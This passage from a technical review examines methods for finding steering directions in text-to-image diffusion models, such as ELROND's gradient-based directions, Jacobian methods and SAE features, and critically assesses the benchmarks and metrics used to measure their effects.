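where Σ is the covariance of the pictures in their compressed form. A component ranks high if the pictures differ a lot in some respect and the word's embedding has a strong influence on it. A real denoiser only approximates this, since its estimate still depends somewhat on the noise.

The evidence for choosing the highest noise level is modest. Over 500 pairs, the DreamSim distance between the steered picture and its target was 0.404 with gradients from the noisiest of 50 steps and 0.415 with gradients from step 36. Skierś and colleagues also found that the gradients are longest at high noise, which they interpret as a sign that the model relies most on the text there. But the gradients grow with noise partly because the one-step estimate divides by α_t, which gives J a factor of σ_t/α_t. This factor is about 1.3 when α_t is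 0.6 and about 10 when α_t is 0.1.

They also compared PCA on smaller sets of gradients with PCA on 50,000, and chose 30,000 as the best compromise between accuracy and computing time. To test reproducibility, they generated two separate sets of 5,000 pictures, collected 25,000 gradients from each and compared the two PCA subspaces. On average, 93% of one subspace lay inside the other, whereas two unrelated 70-dimensional subspaces of the embedding would overlap by only about 3%. The subspace is therefore highly reproducible, but the individual directions may be less so, because PCA can rotate components with similar variances within the same subspace.

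### What the argument leaves open

The derivation shows that the gradients lie in the effective subspace, but they may not span it. Every gradient is Jᵀ times a residual, so the gradients miss any attribute that is the same in all the pictures. If all the residuals in the small case were multiples of (−1, −2), all the gradients would be multiples of (−4, −4, 0), and PCA would find only one direction even though the model responds to two. This is a particular concern for distilled models because their pictures of a prompt are nearly alike, so the gradients could miss variety that a change in the embedding would still produce.

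The derivation also doesn't show that any single component has a clear meaning. In the small case, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the same plane as (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the proof holds for both pairs. PCA or the SAE determines which pair is used, with the same weaknesses as in the example of the beard and the smile. Skierś and colleagues acknowledge that some of their directions are hard to interpret. Some have almost no visible effect, and others produce odd textures or chaotic pixel changes.

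J describes how the model responds to tiny changes around the original embedding, but steering makes large changes. At a strength of 40, the embedding may have moved far enough that the model responds to different directions.

The proof doesn't require the second picture to show the same concept. The gradients would lie in the effective subspace even if every second picture were replaced with random numbers. A random embedding vector has only about 3% of its squared length in that subspace, which has around 70 of the 2,048 dimensions. Outperforming random vectors is therefore weak evidence for the method as a whole, as it was for PCA on the U-Net's bottleneck. A fairer baseline would use the model's sensitivity alone, without any second pictures.

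### A test on shapes with known attributes

Nobody has a complete list of the ways monsters can differ to check the monster directions against, so Skierś and colleagues also tested ELROND on synthetic shapes with known attributes. They compared the subspace that the gradients span with the true one. Recall, the share of the true subspace that the gradients cover, was between 0.94 and 0.97. Precision, the share of the gradients' subspace that belongs to the true one, was only 0.73 for the circle, because the method found eight dimensions instead of six. This is consistent with the recall, since 97% of six dimensions is about 5.8, and 5.8 out of eight is 0.73.

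Curvature could explain the two extra dimensions. The derivation applies to one J at a time, and J can differ from picture to picture. If it does, each picture has a slightly different effective subspace, and together these subspaces span more dimensions than any one of them. Similarly, the passenger on the Ferris wheel can move along only one line at any moment, but the lines from a full turn span two dimensions.

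The test estimated dimensions with VAEase, a kind of autoencoder from *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). VAEase learns how many active dimensions the data need, whereas a TopK SAE requires k to be set in advance. Lu and colleagues point out that the true dimension of real data is generally unknown, which is a good reason to use artificial shapes.

The match with single attributes was looser. Correlations with the true differences in attributes ranged from 0.37 to 0.74, so the best match accounts for about 55% of the variance and the worst for about 14%. The test is therefore much better evidence that gradients find roughly the right subspace than that they separate the attributes in it. The test also used far simpler pictures than SDXL's, where PCA keeps ten times as many dimensions as the circle has.

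### Counting a concept's dimensions

The first version of the ELROND paper, from February 2026, also turned the number of dimensions into a measure of how complex a concept is for a given model. The quantity it aims at is the local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which you can move from a point without leaving the surface on which the data lie. Skierś and colleagues estimated it by counting the components of the gradients whose variance exceeds a noise floor. They compared five general concepts with a more specific one each:

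| Pair of concepts | General one | Specific one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and sedan | 95 | 78 | 17 |
| Cat and Siamese | 77 | 60 | 17 |
| Monster and troll | 74 | 52 | 22 |
| Person and woman | 68 | 57 | 11 |
| Dog and poodle | 65 | 48 | 17 |

The general concept scored higher in every pair, which would happen by chance one time in 32. The scores make less sense when compared across pairs. "Person" scored lower than "sedan", although the paper gives "human" as an example of a complex concept. The first version also listed the number of components for SDXL and the distilled SDXL-DMD. The distilled model had more for "monster" (74 against 54) and "car" (95 against 88), even though distillation makes pictures of one prompt less varied.

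The counting method may be partly responsible. ELROND's PCA threshold is a share of the total variance, so if one component grows, the shares of all the others shrink and some can drop below the threshold. The count can then fall even though the concept has lost no dimensions. The count depends on how evenly the variance is spread as well as on how many directions there are.

### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

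Several methods use the model's sensitivity alone. The right singular vectors of J are the input directions that change the output most per unit of length, in descending order, and the singular values measure how much. These vectors are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, whereas ELROND's components at the highest noise level are approximately the eigenvectors of JᵀΣJ. The two sets agree if the pictures vary equally in every direction. In the small example above, the first singular vector is (1, 0, 0), because the model doubles the first number. But if the pictures' second number has nine times the variance of the first, JᵀΣJ has 4, 9 and 0 on its diagonal, and the first component becomes (0, 1, 0).

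SeFa applies this idea to a GAN's first layer, where J is the weight matrix. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*, extended it to deeper layers of StyleGAN2 by taking the Jacobian at one fixed w. Their method avoids computing the full matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and then by Jᵀ until it converges to the top singular vector, which takes a few seconds.

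The comparison used four collections of synthetic pictures with known attributes and scored each method by its mutual information gap. For each attribute, the gap is the difference between how informative the best direction's coordinate is about that attribute and how informative the second-best direction's is. A score of 1 would mean that only one direction is informative about each attribute.

| Directions from | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
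|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on w (GANSpace) | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
| Weights (SeFa) | 0.137 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
| Jacobian of deeper layers | 0.098 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.352 |

No method did best on every dataset. The Jacobian did best on 3D Shapes and worst on Cars3D and MPI3D, and its results varied more between runs. All the scores are well below 1, so even in these simple datasets the attributes shared directions.

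#### Directions for one noisy picture

*Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) derives directions from the Jacobian of the U-Net's bottleneck activation with respect to the noisy image. Each direction is a change to the noisy image itself, applied at a single denoising step. Edits at the highest noise level changed age or species, while edits 60% of the way up the noise schedule changed details such as the colour of the nose or the facial expression. All the top directions computed with the prompt "lion" were lion-related.

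Each picture has its own directions, so someone who wants curly hair in ten portraits would have to search ten lists. Park and colleagues instead transfer a direction to another picture by converting it into its effect on the bottleneck, projecting that effect onto the other picture's top directions and converting the result back. The transfer worked at the highest noise level, where different pictures had the most similar directions, and less well at 60%. This gives some support to ELROND, which needs one fixed direction to work for many pictures and collects its gradients at the highest noise level, but the support is indirect because ELROND uses a different Jacobian. Park and colleagues also report that adding a beard turned a woman into a man, and that some edits in Stable Diffusion changed the picture abruptly.

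Two later methods restrict such edits to part of the picture. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) computes a separate Jacobian for each region, such as the eyes or the mouth, and splits it into a part shared by the regions and a part specific to each. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, start from a direction that changes the chosen region and remove every component that would change the rest of the picture. This works because, as in the derivation of ELROND, moving along a direction w with Jw = 0 does not change the estimate.

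Chen and colleagues also studied the Jacobian J, which describes how the one-step estimate responds to changes in the noisy image. At noise levels between 0.2 and 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, the rank of J was less than a tenth of the number of dimensions, so changing the image in most directions hardly affected the estimate. At 0.7, a linear prediction from J remained accurate even for a step of length 40. Close to pure noise, however, J had nearly full rank. ELROND also works close to pure noise, but it uses the Jacobian with respect to a word's embedding, so these results don't transfer directly to it.

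#### Directions for the whole prompt

The method most similar to ELROND is in *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues, 2026). It computes the Jacobian of the noise estimate with respect to the embedding of the entire prompt, at one noisy image, and takes the top singular vectors. To generate several images, it assigns each one its own group of these vectors, adds a random mixture of that group to the prompt embedding, and fades the mixture out during denoising. The aim is variety, so nobody needs to name the directions. The method recomputes them for each prompt and can do so again partway through a run.

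The test used 500 captions with five pictures each. In SDXL, the average similarity between pictures of the same caption, measured with features from the vision model DINOv2, fell from 0.690 to 0.564. The CLIP score fell only from 32.0 to 31.4, so the pictures became much more varied while still matching the captions nearly as well. In the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the similarity fell from 0.595 to 0.566. A method called CADS, which adds random noise to the prompt embedding, lowered it further, to 0.547.

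*JIVE* (2026) finds that random perturbations usually lie mostly along directions with little effect, which makes the success of CADS surprising. In the two distilled models it examines, the singular values drop quickly after the first few. But a random vector with only 3% of its squared length in the effective subspace still moves the embedding there if it is long enough, provided the rest of the vector does no harm.

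Dehayem Kenfouo and colleagues also compared their directions with those of Park and colleagues on the same starting picture. Changes to the noisy image mainly affected local details, and at higher strengths they produced harsh outlines and distorted shapes. Changes to the prompt embedding altered the picture's meaning more broadly, with different directions affecting different attributes. This favours steering the text embedding, but the evidence comes from looking at example pictures. They did not compare their singular vectors with ELROND's directions, which would show what the second pictures contribute.

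### Gradients from contrasting prompts

If the user can name the attribute, the residual can come from two prompts instead of two images. *Continuous, Subject-Specific Attribute Control in T2I Models by Identifying Semantic Directions* (Baumann, Krause et al., 2024) presents two ways to do this for an attribute such as age. The simpler one subtracts the embedding of the word "person" in "a young person" from its embedding in "an old person" and averages the differences over many such pairs of prompts. This works because the text encoder's vector for the noun already contains information about the adjective.

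The other method learns the direction Δe through the denoiser. It generates a picture of a person, adds noise to it and makes three one-step estimates of the clean image, one each for the plain prompt, the "old" prompt and the "young" prompt. The target is the plain estimate plus α times the difference between the other two, where α is a random number that can be negative. Training adjusts Δe until adding αΔe to the embedding of "person" brings the plain prompt's estimate close to this target. Expanding the loss as before, its gradient at the start of training, when Δe is zero, is

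−2α²Jᵀ(x̂_old − x̂_young)

where x̂_old and x̂_young are the two estimates. This is ELROND's formula with a different residual. The difference between the two prompts selects the attribute, and training on many random pictures averages out incidental changes. ELROND's residual contains every difference between two pictures at once, so it needs PCA or an SAE to sort them out afterwards.

Baumann and colleagues compared simple subtraction with learned directions on SDXL by plotting the change in the attribute against the overall change in the picture. The two methods performed about equally well towards the positive end of an attribute, such as "old". Towards the negative end, subtraction tended to alter the rest of the picture considerably when it changed the attribute. The subtraction direction for a car's price also flipped the car's orientation, a side effect that largely disappeared with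 the learned direction.

Other results bear on ELROND's choice to steer a single word. Baumann and colleagues learned a change to the whole prompt embedding from one picture and its caption. When they kept only the part of the change belonging to one noun, the edit still worked and mostly affected that subject. A change learned for "woman" in one prompt had a similar effect on "woman" in another, and even on "man". Directions learned on SDXL also worked in other models that use one of its two text encoders.

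They also found that, for large changes, the image sometimes stayed much the same along most of a straight line and then changed substantially over a short stretch. They conclude that the embedding space is smooth locally but not globally, so ELROND may have the same problem at high steering strengths.

Skierś and colleagues object that contrasting prompts can't uncover variations nobody has thought of, because someone must know the attribute in advance. This matters little for attributes such as age or the price of a car, and the user gets a labelled direction without inspecting a list of candidates.

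## What the gradient directions change in generated images

If the derivation is right, a push along one of ELROND's directions should change the picture more than a push of the same length in an arbitrary direction. Skierś and colleagues tested this for the concepts car, cat, dog, monster and person. They then tested whether the directions can restore the variety that a distilled model lost.

### Found directions and random directions

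An experiment compared ELROND's directions with random directions of equal length, using 2,000 pairs of pictures for each concept. In each pair, one picture came from the plain prompt and the other from the same prompt with a direction added to the concept's embedding. The experiment measured the average DreamSim distance between the two pictures in a pair.

| Concept | Random directions | ELROND's directions |
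|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.085 | 0.249 |
| Cat | 0.068 | 0.230 |
| Dog | 0.073 | 0.223 |
| Monster | 0.095 | 0.288 |
| Person | 0.091 | 0.261 |

ELROND's directions changed the pictures about three times as much as random directions did, a smaller gap than a simple calculation suggests. In a random vector, 3% of the squared length lies in the effective subspace, which corresponds to about 18% of the length. If the change in the picture were proportional to that part, random directions would have about a fifth of the effect of ELROND's, rather than a third. Perhaps DreamSim distance doesn't grow in proportion to the push, or perhaps the dimensions that PCA discards still affect the picture a little.

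*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) uses a harder baseline than random directions. It takes the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same covariance as real ones. If a model represents features as directions, such a difference is a mixture of those features. A similar baseline for ELROND would be the difference between the embeddings of two unrelated words, scaled to the same length as ELROND's directions. If this difference changed an image of a monster as much as ELROND's directions do, the gradients would be adding little to what the text encoder already supplies.

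### Three directions at a time

In the main experiments, the program picks three directions at random for each picture and adds a combination of them to the concept's word, at a strength of 40 (60 for "person"). On SDXL-DMD, this made the pictures of all five concepts more varied than either the model's own or SliderSpace's.

Skierś and colleagues also compared the two methods with equal computation, which limited ELROND to about 2,500 gradients. In the table below, variety is the average DreamSim distance between pictures of the same concept, and the CLIP score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how well the pictures match the prompt.

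| Concept | Variety: ELROND | Variety: SliderSpace | CLIP score: ELROND | CLIP score: SliderSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.481 | 0.527 | 0.257 | 0.251 |
| Cat | 0.399 | 0.293 | 0.269 | 0.276 |
| Dog | 0.515 | 0.512 | 0.265 | 0.269 |
| Monster | 0.594 | 0.526 | 0.247 | 0.256 |
| Person | 0.617 | 0.563 | 0.241 | 0.250 |

ELROND's images were clearly more varied than SliderSpace's for cats, monsters and people. SliderSpace's were more varied for cars, and the two tied for dogs. But for every concept, the method with more variety also had the lower CLIP score, so the two methods may differ mainly in how strongly they steer the images.

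The strength sweep makes this more likely. Skierś and colleagues generated 2,000 monsters at each of several strengths from 1 to 100. Up to a strength of about 10, variety grew slowly and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, hardly changed. Beyond that, variety rose steadily and the CLIP score fell steadily. At a strength of 100, PCA directions reached a variety of 0.747 with a CLIP score of 0.231, and SAE directions reached 0.720 with 0.235. A user can get nearly any amount of variety by turning up the strength, and Skierś and colleagues describe 40 only as a reasonable choice. A fairer comparison would run each method at many strengths and compare their variety at the same CLIP score.

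Even random noise can make pictures more varied. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) adds it to the internal features of an image model, but the pictures then match the prompt less well, and stronger noise also causes visible artefacts. Choosing the direction of the change seems to help. *STRIDE* (2026) perturbs the features of single-step models along principal components. On one set of prompts, this reduced the similarity between pictures generated from the same prompt by 10.9% and slightly raised the CLIP score. On another set, a version without PCA reduced the similarity by only 0.7%.

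More variety is also not always better. Gandikota and Bau measured a variety of 0.484 for "Person" in SDXL and 0.347 in its student, SDXL-DMD. ELROND's 0.617 comes from different prompts and settings, but it suggests that steering can make the student more varied than its teacher. Variety doesn't measure whether the steered pictures resemble the teacher's, and Skierś and colleagues used FID for that.

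### Restoring SDXL's variety to SDXL-DMD

FID uses an image-recognition network called Inception, which turns each picture into 2,048 numbers. For each set of pictures, one computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these vectors. With s for the student's pictures and t for the teacher's, the formula, as *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) gives it, is

FID = ‖μ_s − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_s) + Tr(Σ_t) − 2 Tr((Σ_s^½ Σ_t Σ_s^½)^½)

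where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each picture had only one number, with standard deviation σ, this would simplify to (μ_s − μ_t)² + (σ_s − σ_t)². FID therefore rises if the student's pictures differ from the teacher's on average, if they vary too little, or if they vary too much.

Skierś and colleagues used 10,000 pictures from SDXL as the reference for each concept. They steered SDXL-DMD with three random directions per picture. The directions came from PCA or an SAE on SDXL-DMD, or from an SAE on SDXL. Lower scores are better.

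| Concept | SDXL-DMD, no steering | SliderSpace | PCA, from SDXL-DMD | SAE, from SDXL-DMD | SAE, from SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 37.55 | 31.80 | 26.57 | 26.35 | 25.48 |
| Cat | 38.79 | 21.69 | 23.60 | 19.94 | 19.72 |
| Dog | 50.25 | 38.25 | 32.95 | 25.13 | 24.06 |
| Monster | 103.95 | 136.89 | 107.46 | 99.63 | 95.05 |
| Person | 86.94 | 41.52 | 47.35 | 38.90 | 33.61 |

SAE directions from the teacher did best for every concept, cutting the FID for "person" by 61%. SAE directions from the student did nearly as well, so they can recover most of the lost variety without the teacher's gradients. This partly addresses the concern that a distilled model's images are too similar for its gradients to yield useful directions.

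PCA was less reliable. It did better than SliderSpace for cars, dogs and monsters but worse for cats and people. For monsters, both methods scored worse than no steering, and SliderSpace scored much worse than PCA. Even the best directions lowered the monster score by only 9%.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. The FID scores for SAE and PCA directions differ by 0.22 for cars, and so do those in the two SAE columns for cats. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) explains that computing FID from a limited number of pictures biases it by an amount that can vary between models, which can reverse a ranking. The table also lacks a score for a second batch of SDXL pictures against the first, which would show how low FID can go at this sample size.

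The rows aren't comparable with each other either. The Inception network was trained on ImageNet, whose photo categories include over a hundred dog breeds but no monsters. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) warns that FID can mislead for pictures unlike ImageNet's, including faces. Scores of about 100 for monsters and about 25 for dogs therefore don't mean that SDXL-DMD draws dogs four times as faithfully.

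Matching means and covariances is also a weak form of agreement. *MIND* (2026) points out that two very different sets can have the same mean and covariance. If half the teacher's monsters were at −1 on some scale and half at +1, a student whose monsters followed a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 would match both exactly. Yet most of the student's monsters would be in-between types that the teacher never draws.

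Using the teacher, SDXL, as the reference treats its gaps as correct, so a student that drew good monsters unlike any of SDXL's would get a worse score. FID also compares whole sets of pictures, so it can't show whether any single direction changes one recognisable thing. Directions that each mixed pose, colour and species could still restore the right overall spread.

### Coverage and faithfulness

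Skierś and colleagues also measured precision and recall, which separate two faults that FID combines. Precision is the share of the student's pictures that fall within the range of the teacher's, and recall is the share of the teacher's pictures that fall within the range of the student's. Each cell below gives precision, then recall, in percent.

| Concept | SDXL-DMD, no steering | SliderSpace | PCA, from SDXL-DMD | SAE, from SDXL-DMD |
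|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 16.2 / 19.6 | 16.7 / 46.7 | 13.3 / 48.5 | 14.8 / 47.8 |
| Cat | 23.1 / 12.4 | 13.5 / 43.2 | 9.8 / 64.7 | 13.3 / 48.6 |
| Dog | 14.3 / 20.6 | 19.0 / 57.6 | 8.5 / 72.2 | 11.1 / 61.2 |
| Monster | 5.6 / 11.4 | 6.5 / 44.6 | 5.9 / 54.3 | 6.8 / 47.9 |
| Person | 11.7 / 13.0 | 10.2 / 39.4 | 8.1 / 50.1 | 8.1 / 56.0 |

The recall column shows a severe collapse in the unsteered model, SDXL-DMD, which covers only 11 to 21% of the teacher's pictures. All three methods raise recall a great deal, ELROND more than SliderSpace, but precision generally falls. SAE steering lowered precision for every concept except monsters, and SliderSpace kept it higher than the SAE did for four of the five concepts.

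High recall can be partly an artefact of how it is calculated. The usual method draws a sphere around each of the student's pictures, reaching as far as its nearest few neighbours, and counts the teacher's pictures that fall inside at least one sphere. Widely scattered pictures have distant neighbours and so large spheres, which catch many of the teacher's pictures without resembling them closely. PCA has the highest recall for four concepts and the lowest or joint lowest precision also for four, as one would expect if its pictures were widely scattered.

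In the monster row, PCA and SliderSpace both improved precision and recall but made FID worse. A minority of very strange pictures could account for this, because each one counts only once in precision but can shift the mean and covariance used in FID a lot. The measures also disagree on dogs, where SliderSpace had far better precision than the SAE and nearly the same recall, but an FID about 50% higher.

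### Directions from the teacher

A direction computed in SDXL works in SDXL-DMD because distillation leaves much of the model's internal organisation intact. Gandikota and Bau had shown this with Concept Sliders, which are small adapters for attributes that a user names. An age slider trained on SDXL changed the CLIP score for age by 20.4% in SDXL, 17.8% in SDXL-DMD and 19.0% in SDXL Turbo. Sliders trained on a distilled model mostly worked in SDXL too.

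Skierś and colleagues tried the same transfer on SDXL Turbo, which came from a different distillation method, using PCA directions from SDXL. FID fell for all five concepts:

| Concept | SDXL Turbo | With PCA directions from SDXL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 67.36 | 55.50 | 18% |
| Cat | 70.63 | 65.19 | 8% |
| Dog | 85.78 | 60.58 | 29% |
| Monster | 276.73 | 245.58 | 11% |
| Person | 186.76 | 118.43 | 37% |

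The improvement is consistent, but the steered scores are still far higher than those of unsteered SDXL-DMD. The experiment did not include SAE directions or SliderSpace, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of methods on SDXL-DMD holds for other distilled models.

### Why SAE directions did better than PCA

On SDXL-DMD, SAE directions had a lower FID than PCA directions for all five concepts, by 0.22 for cars and by 3.7 to 8.5 for the others. To explain this, Skierś and colleagues argue that an SAE places more of its features where gradients are common because it is trained to minimize average reconstruction error. Picking features at random then resembles sampling from the real distribution of differences between pictures. PCA finds only the axes of that distribution, so picking among them at random ignores which differences are common.

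This is a conjecture, and the argument for it has a gap. It assumes that a crowded region of gradients needs many dictionary entries, which would be true if the SAE replaced each gradient with the single nearest entry. But in the settings that Skierś and colleagues give for one SAE, 32 features are active at once, so each feature supplies part of many gradients. A feature that is active for half of the gradients can take up one entry, just like a feature that is active for ten, and a random pick is equally likely to choose either. Picking features in proportion to how often they are active would test the idea more directly.

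A simpler explanation for PCA's disadvantage is that the program is as likely to choose the last component as the first and pushes equally hard along both, even though the gradients vary much less along the last. Measuring the strength of each push in standard deviations, as Härkönen and colleagues did in StyleGAN, might remove much of the disadvantage.

The SAE directions may also have a weaker effect at the same strength. In the strength sweep, they produced less variety than PCA directions at a strength of 100 and matched the prompt slightly better. A weaker effect would also explain why the SAE had lower recall and higher precision for most concepts. Since the FID comparison used the same strengths for both, it can't distinguish better directions from a better-chosen strength.

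The SAEs also offer about 15 to 30 times as many directions as PCA. But PCA's 74 components for "monster" already allow 64,824 different sets of three, so PCA doesn't run out of combinations. The SAE has about 1,400 "monster" features in a space of roughly 74 dimensions, or 19 per dimension, so many of them must overlap heavily, and the larger number doesn't mean that the SAE found a richer structure.

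The number of active features also depends on the size of the dictionary. Skierś and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on the same 50,000 monster gradients. With 2,048 entries, 1,497 were active for at least one gradient. With 65,536 entries, 9,228 were active, or 14% of the dictionary. They kept the smallest dictionary because it was the most efficient. The number of active features therefore doesn't measure how many ways monsters can differ.

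The user study doesn't help to choose between the decompositions because it included only the PCA variant. Its 40 volunteers made 764 comparisons between a grid of PCA-steered pictures and a grid from SDXL, SDXL-DMD or SliderSpace, and chose which grid was more useful, which was more diverse and which was more creative. The instructions told them to judge the main subject and ignore style and background. DreamSim and FID include style and background, so the study and these automatic scores measure somewhat different kinds of variety.

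### Repairs that need no directions

Undoing mode collapse alone can take less compute. Gandikota and Bau used SDXL for the first of the student's four steps. The average DreamSim distance rose from 0.264 to 0.350, slightly above SDXL's 0.337, and FID against COCO photographs fell from 15.52 to 10.79, below SDXL's 12.74. Generation was as fast as with SDXL-DMD alone, but both models have to be in memory. Skipping the student's first step needs only one model and gave an FID of 10.12, but the images matched the prompt somewhat less well than with two models. The first step matters so much because distilled models fix the composition in that step, whereas SDXL takes about 30% of its steps to do so.

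Later methods for restoring variety also work on the start of the process. Tang and colleagues train an added component that affects only the first step and has 0.00196% as many parameters as the model. On a four-step version of Flux, it raised their diversity score by 48.3%. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and optimise the starting noise, which restores variety in SDXL Turbo and Flux-schnell.

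Skierś and colleagues did not include these repairs in their FID table, so it is unclear whether ELROND restores variety better than the repairs do. ELROND also needs new gradients for every concept, whereas Gandikota and Bau's method works for any prompt. ELROND's advantage is that users can reuse a direction that gave a good result. With the other repairs, variety still depends on the starting noise, so users can only try again with new noise.

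### Steering one subject, and failures

Because ELROND steers single words, a user can steer two subjects in one picture separately. Skierś and colleagues generated pictures from prompts such as "A picture of a monster and a car" and added one direction to "monster" and another to "car". SDXL sets the layout early, so they left the first 5 of 50 steps unsteered. In the example pictures, each direction mainly changed its own subject. SliderSpace's adapters act on the whole model, and a slider often affects everything in the picture.

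The separation can break down at high strengths, because a word's embedding also reflects its neighbours. In some examples, a strong push on one subject changed the other. Skierś and colleagues show selected pictures of successes and failures but don't report how often either occurs. They also don't say what share of their directions have no effect or produce only artefacts. That share matters more to someone who has to look through 1,400 features than to someone who only wants random variety, because each picture combines three directions and one with no effect does no harm.

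The method also produced directions in Flux-schnell that changed the style of a car, the breed or coat of a dog, and the apparent demographic group or surroundings of a person. Some changed the composition, so that a dog lay down or a person appeared from behind. These results are also example pictures without scores.

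## Testing whether a direction controls what its label says

Labeling a direction "red" implies three claims: that the pictures that activate it have redness in common, that adding it makes a picture redder, and that little else in the picture changes. Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. For example, SAE training doesn't guarantee that a feature's decoder direction adds the same thing that activates the feature. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a gap between how interpretable SAEs are in language models and how useful they are for steering. D-Scope, Xu and colleagues' method for studying SAEs on diffusion transformers, can be used to test each claim separately.

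### Finding a feature from a few words

RIEBench's ranking needs a picture that already shows the desired attribute, but Xu and colleagues wanted to start from a phrase such as "red dress". A phrase can't be compared with a decoder direction because the text embedding and the generator's activations are in different spaces, so D-Scope links the two through the pictures that activate each feature.

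The preparation happens once per SAE. The program generates 10,000 pictures and finds where each feature is most active in each picture. For each feature, it keeps the 64 pictures with the highest activations and cuts a small patch from each, centred on that position. It drops any feature that is active in fewer than 64 pictures. SigLIP 2, a model that places pictures and texts in one space as CLIP does, turns each patch into an embedding. The program then averages each feature's 64 embeddings, giving more weight to patches with higher activation.

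In direct retrieval, the program embeds a phrase with SigLIP 2 and selects the feature whose average patch embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the phrase's embedding. With "red dress", this can select a feature for dresses, because the phrase names the object as well as the colour. Contrastive retrieval subtracts the embedding of a reference phrase, here "dress", and searches with the difference.

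Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for "dress" and one for "red". Let "red dress" be (0.8, 0.6) and "dress" be (1, 0). Let a dress feature have the average patch embedding (0.96, 0.28) and a red feature (0.28, 0.96). Direct retrieval with "red dress" scores the dress feature 0.94 and the red feature 0.80, so it wrongly selects the dress feature. Subtracting "dress" from "red dress" gives (−0.2, 0.6), or (−0.32, 0.95) after scaling to length 1. The dress feature scores −0.04 against this vector and the red feature scores 0.82.

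To steer, the program adds the selected decoder direction at every denoising step, but only inside the object:

h' = h + M ρ R û

Here û is the decoder direction scaled to length 1. M is 1 at positions inside the object, which a segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines in the unsteered picture, and 0 elsewhere. R is the typical length of the activations at that layer and step, so ρ = 0.3 means a push 30% as long as a typical activation. Scaling by R makes strengths comparable between models, unlike the raw strengths of 40 or 4,000 in earlier work.

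### Accurate reconstruction with few usable features

Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs across two one-step diffusion transformers (SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt), five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the input, such as centring it. Each SAE had 18,432 features for activations of 1,152 numbers.

One TopK SAE, at an early layer of Nitro, explained 99.97% of the variance using about 276 features, or 1.5% of its dictionary. Xu and colleagues sampled 184 of its features, and only one was active in enough pictures to provide 64 patches. A few axes with very large variance, like those in Flux, would explain how so few features reconstructed so well. In all 30 matched pairs of SAEs, the one at the latest layer reconstructed worse than the one at the earliest layer but used more of its dictionary. For example, a TopK SAE at the latest layer of SANA-Sprint explained only 85%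 of the variance but used every feature.

An interpretability score can hide the same problem if it averages only the features that pass a filter. Xu and colleagues used DINOv3 embeddings to measure how similar each feature's patches were to one another. With mean centring, JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly higher than TopK SAEs (0.234 against 0.225). But only 6% of the sampled JumpReLU features were active in enough pictures to receive a score, compared with 75% of the TopK features. Someone looking for a particular attribute would have far more features to choose from in the TopK dictionaries.

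Having more features to choose from helped steering up to a point. Centring gave L1 and JumpReLU SAEs 1.8 to 4.4 times as many searchable features and improved their steering scores in 22 of 24 comparisons. TopK SAEs already had more than 10,000 searchable features without centring, and adding more did not consistently help. On Nitro, when Xu and colleagues left out the three weakest dictionaries, the remaining dictionaries with more searchable features tended to steer worse.

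### A benchmark of 1,000 edits

The steering benchmark has 100 target attributes, such as a red dress, a metal chair, curly hair or an open umbrella, with ten prompts for each. Five of the prompts don't mention the attribute, and the other five specify a competing one, such as a green dress.

Two measurements test the claims about change and preservation. The gain is the rise in SigLIP 2 similarity between the phrase and a crop around the object, over the unsteered picture. The change to the surroundings is the LPIPS distance between the steered and unsteered pictures outside the object. The benchmark compares single features with two references that need more information. The first generates the picture from a rewritten prompt that names the attribute. The second, the dense difference, takes the average activation inside the object in that picture, subtracts the same average for the original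 picture, and adds the result as a steering direction inside the same mask.

The table gives the gain, then the change to the surroundings, both in thousandths. Xu and colleagues steered SANA, the slower teacher model of SANA-Sprint, with SANA-Sprint's dictionaries.

| Method | SANA-Sprint | Nitro-1-PixArt | SANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 / 393 | 36.4 / 290 | 39.3 / 421 |
| Dense difference | 38.8 / 147 | 29.0 / 60 | 34.8 / 219 |
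| Best dictionary, one feature, contrastive retrieval | 33.4 / 166 | 22.6 / about 55 | 30.0 / 242 |
| Average gain of 15 dictionaries, contrastive retrieval | 30.6 | 19.9 | 28.4 |
| Average gain of 15 dictionaries, direct retrieval | 21.8 | 17.9 | 19.8 |

The best single features reached 86%, 78% and 86% of the gain from the dense difference. Averaged over all 15 dictionaries, the figures were 79%, 69% and 82%. These results are impressive for a single feature that the program chose from a phrase alone. Colours and textures were easier to change than shapes and states, such as whether an umbrella is open.

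Contrastive retrieval gave a higher average gain than direct retrieval for every dictionary on every generator. It also reduced the change outside the object for 14 of 15 dictionaries on Nitro and 8 of 15 on SANA-Sprint, but increased it for all 15 on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest that this effect varies because retrieval uses only the images that activate a feature, while the change outside the object depends on what the decoder direction writes into the model.

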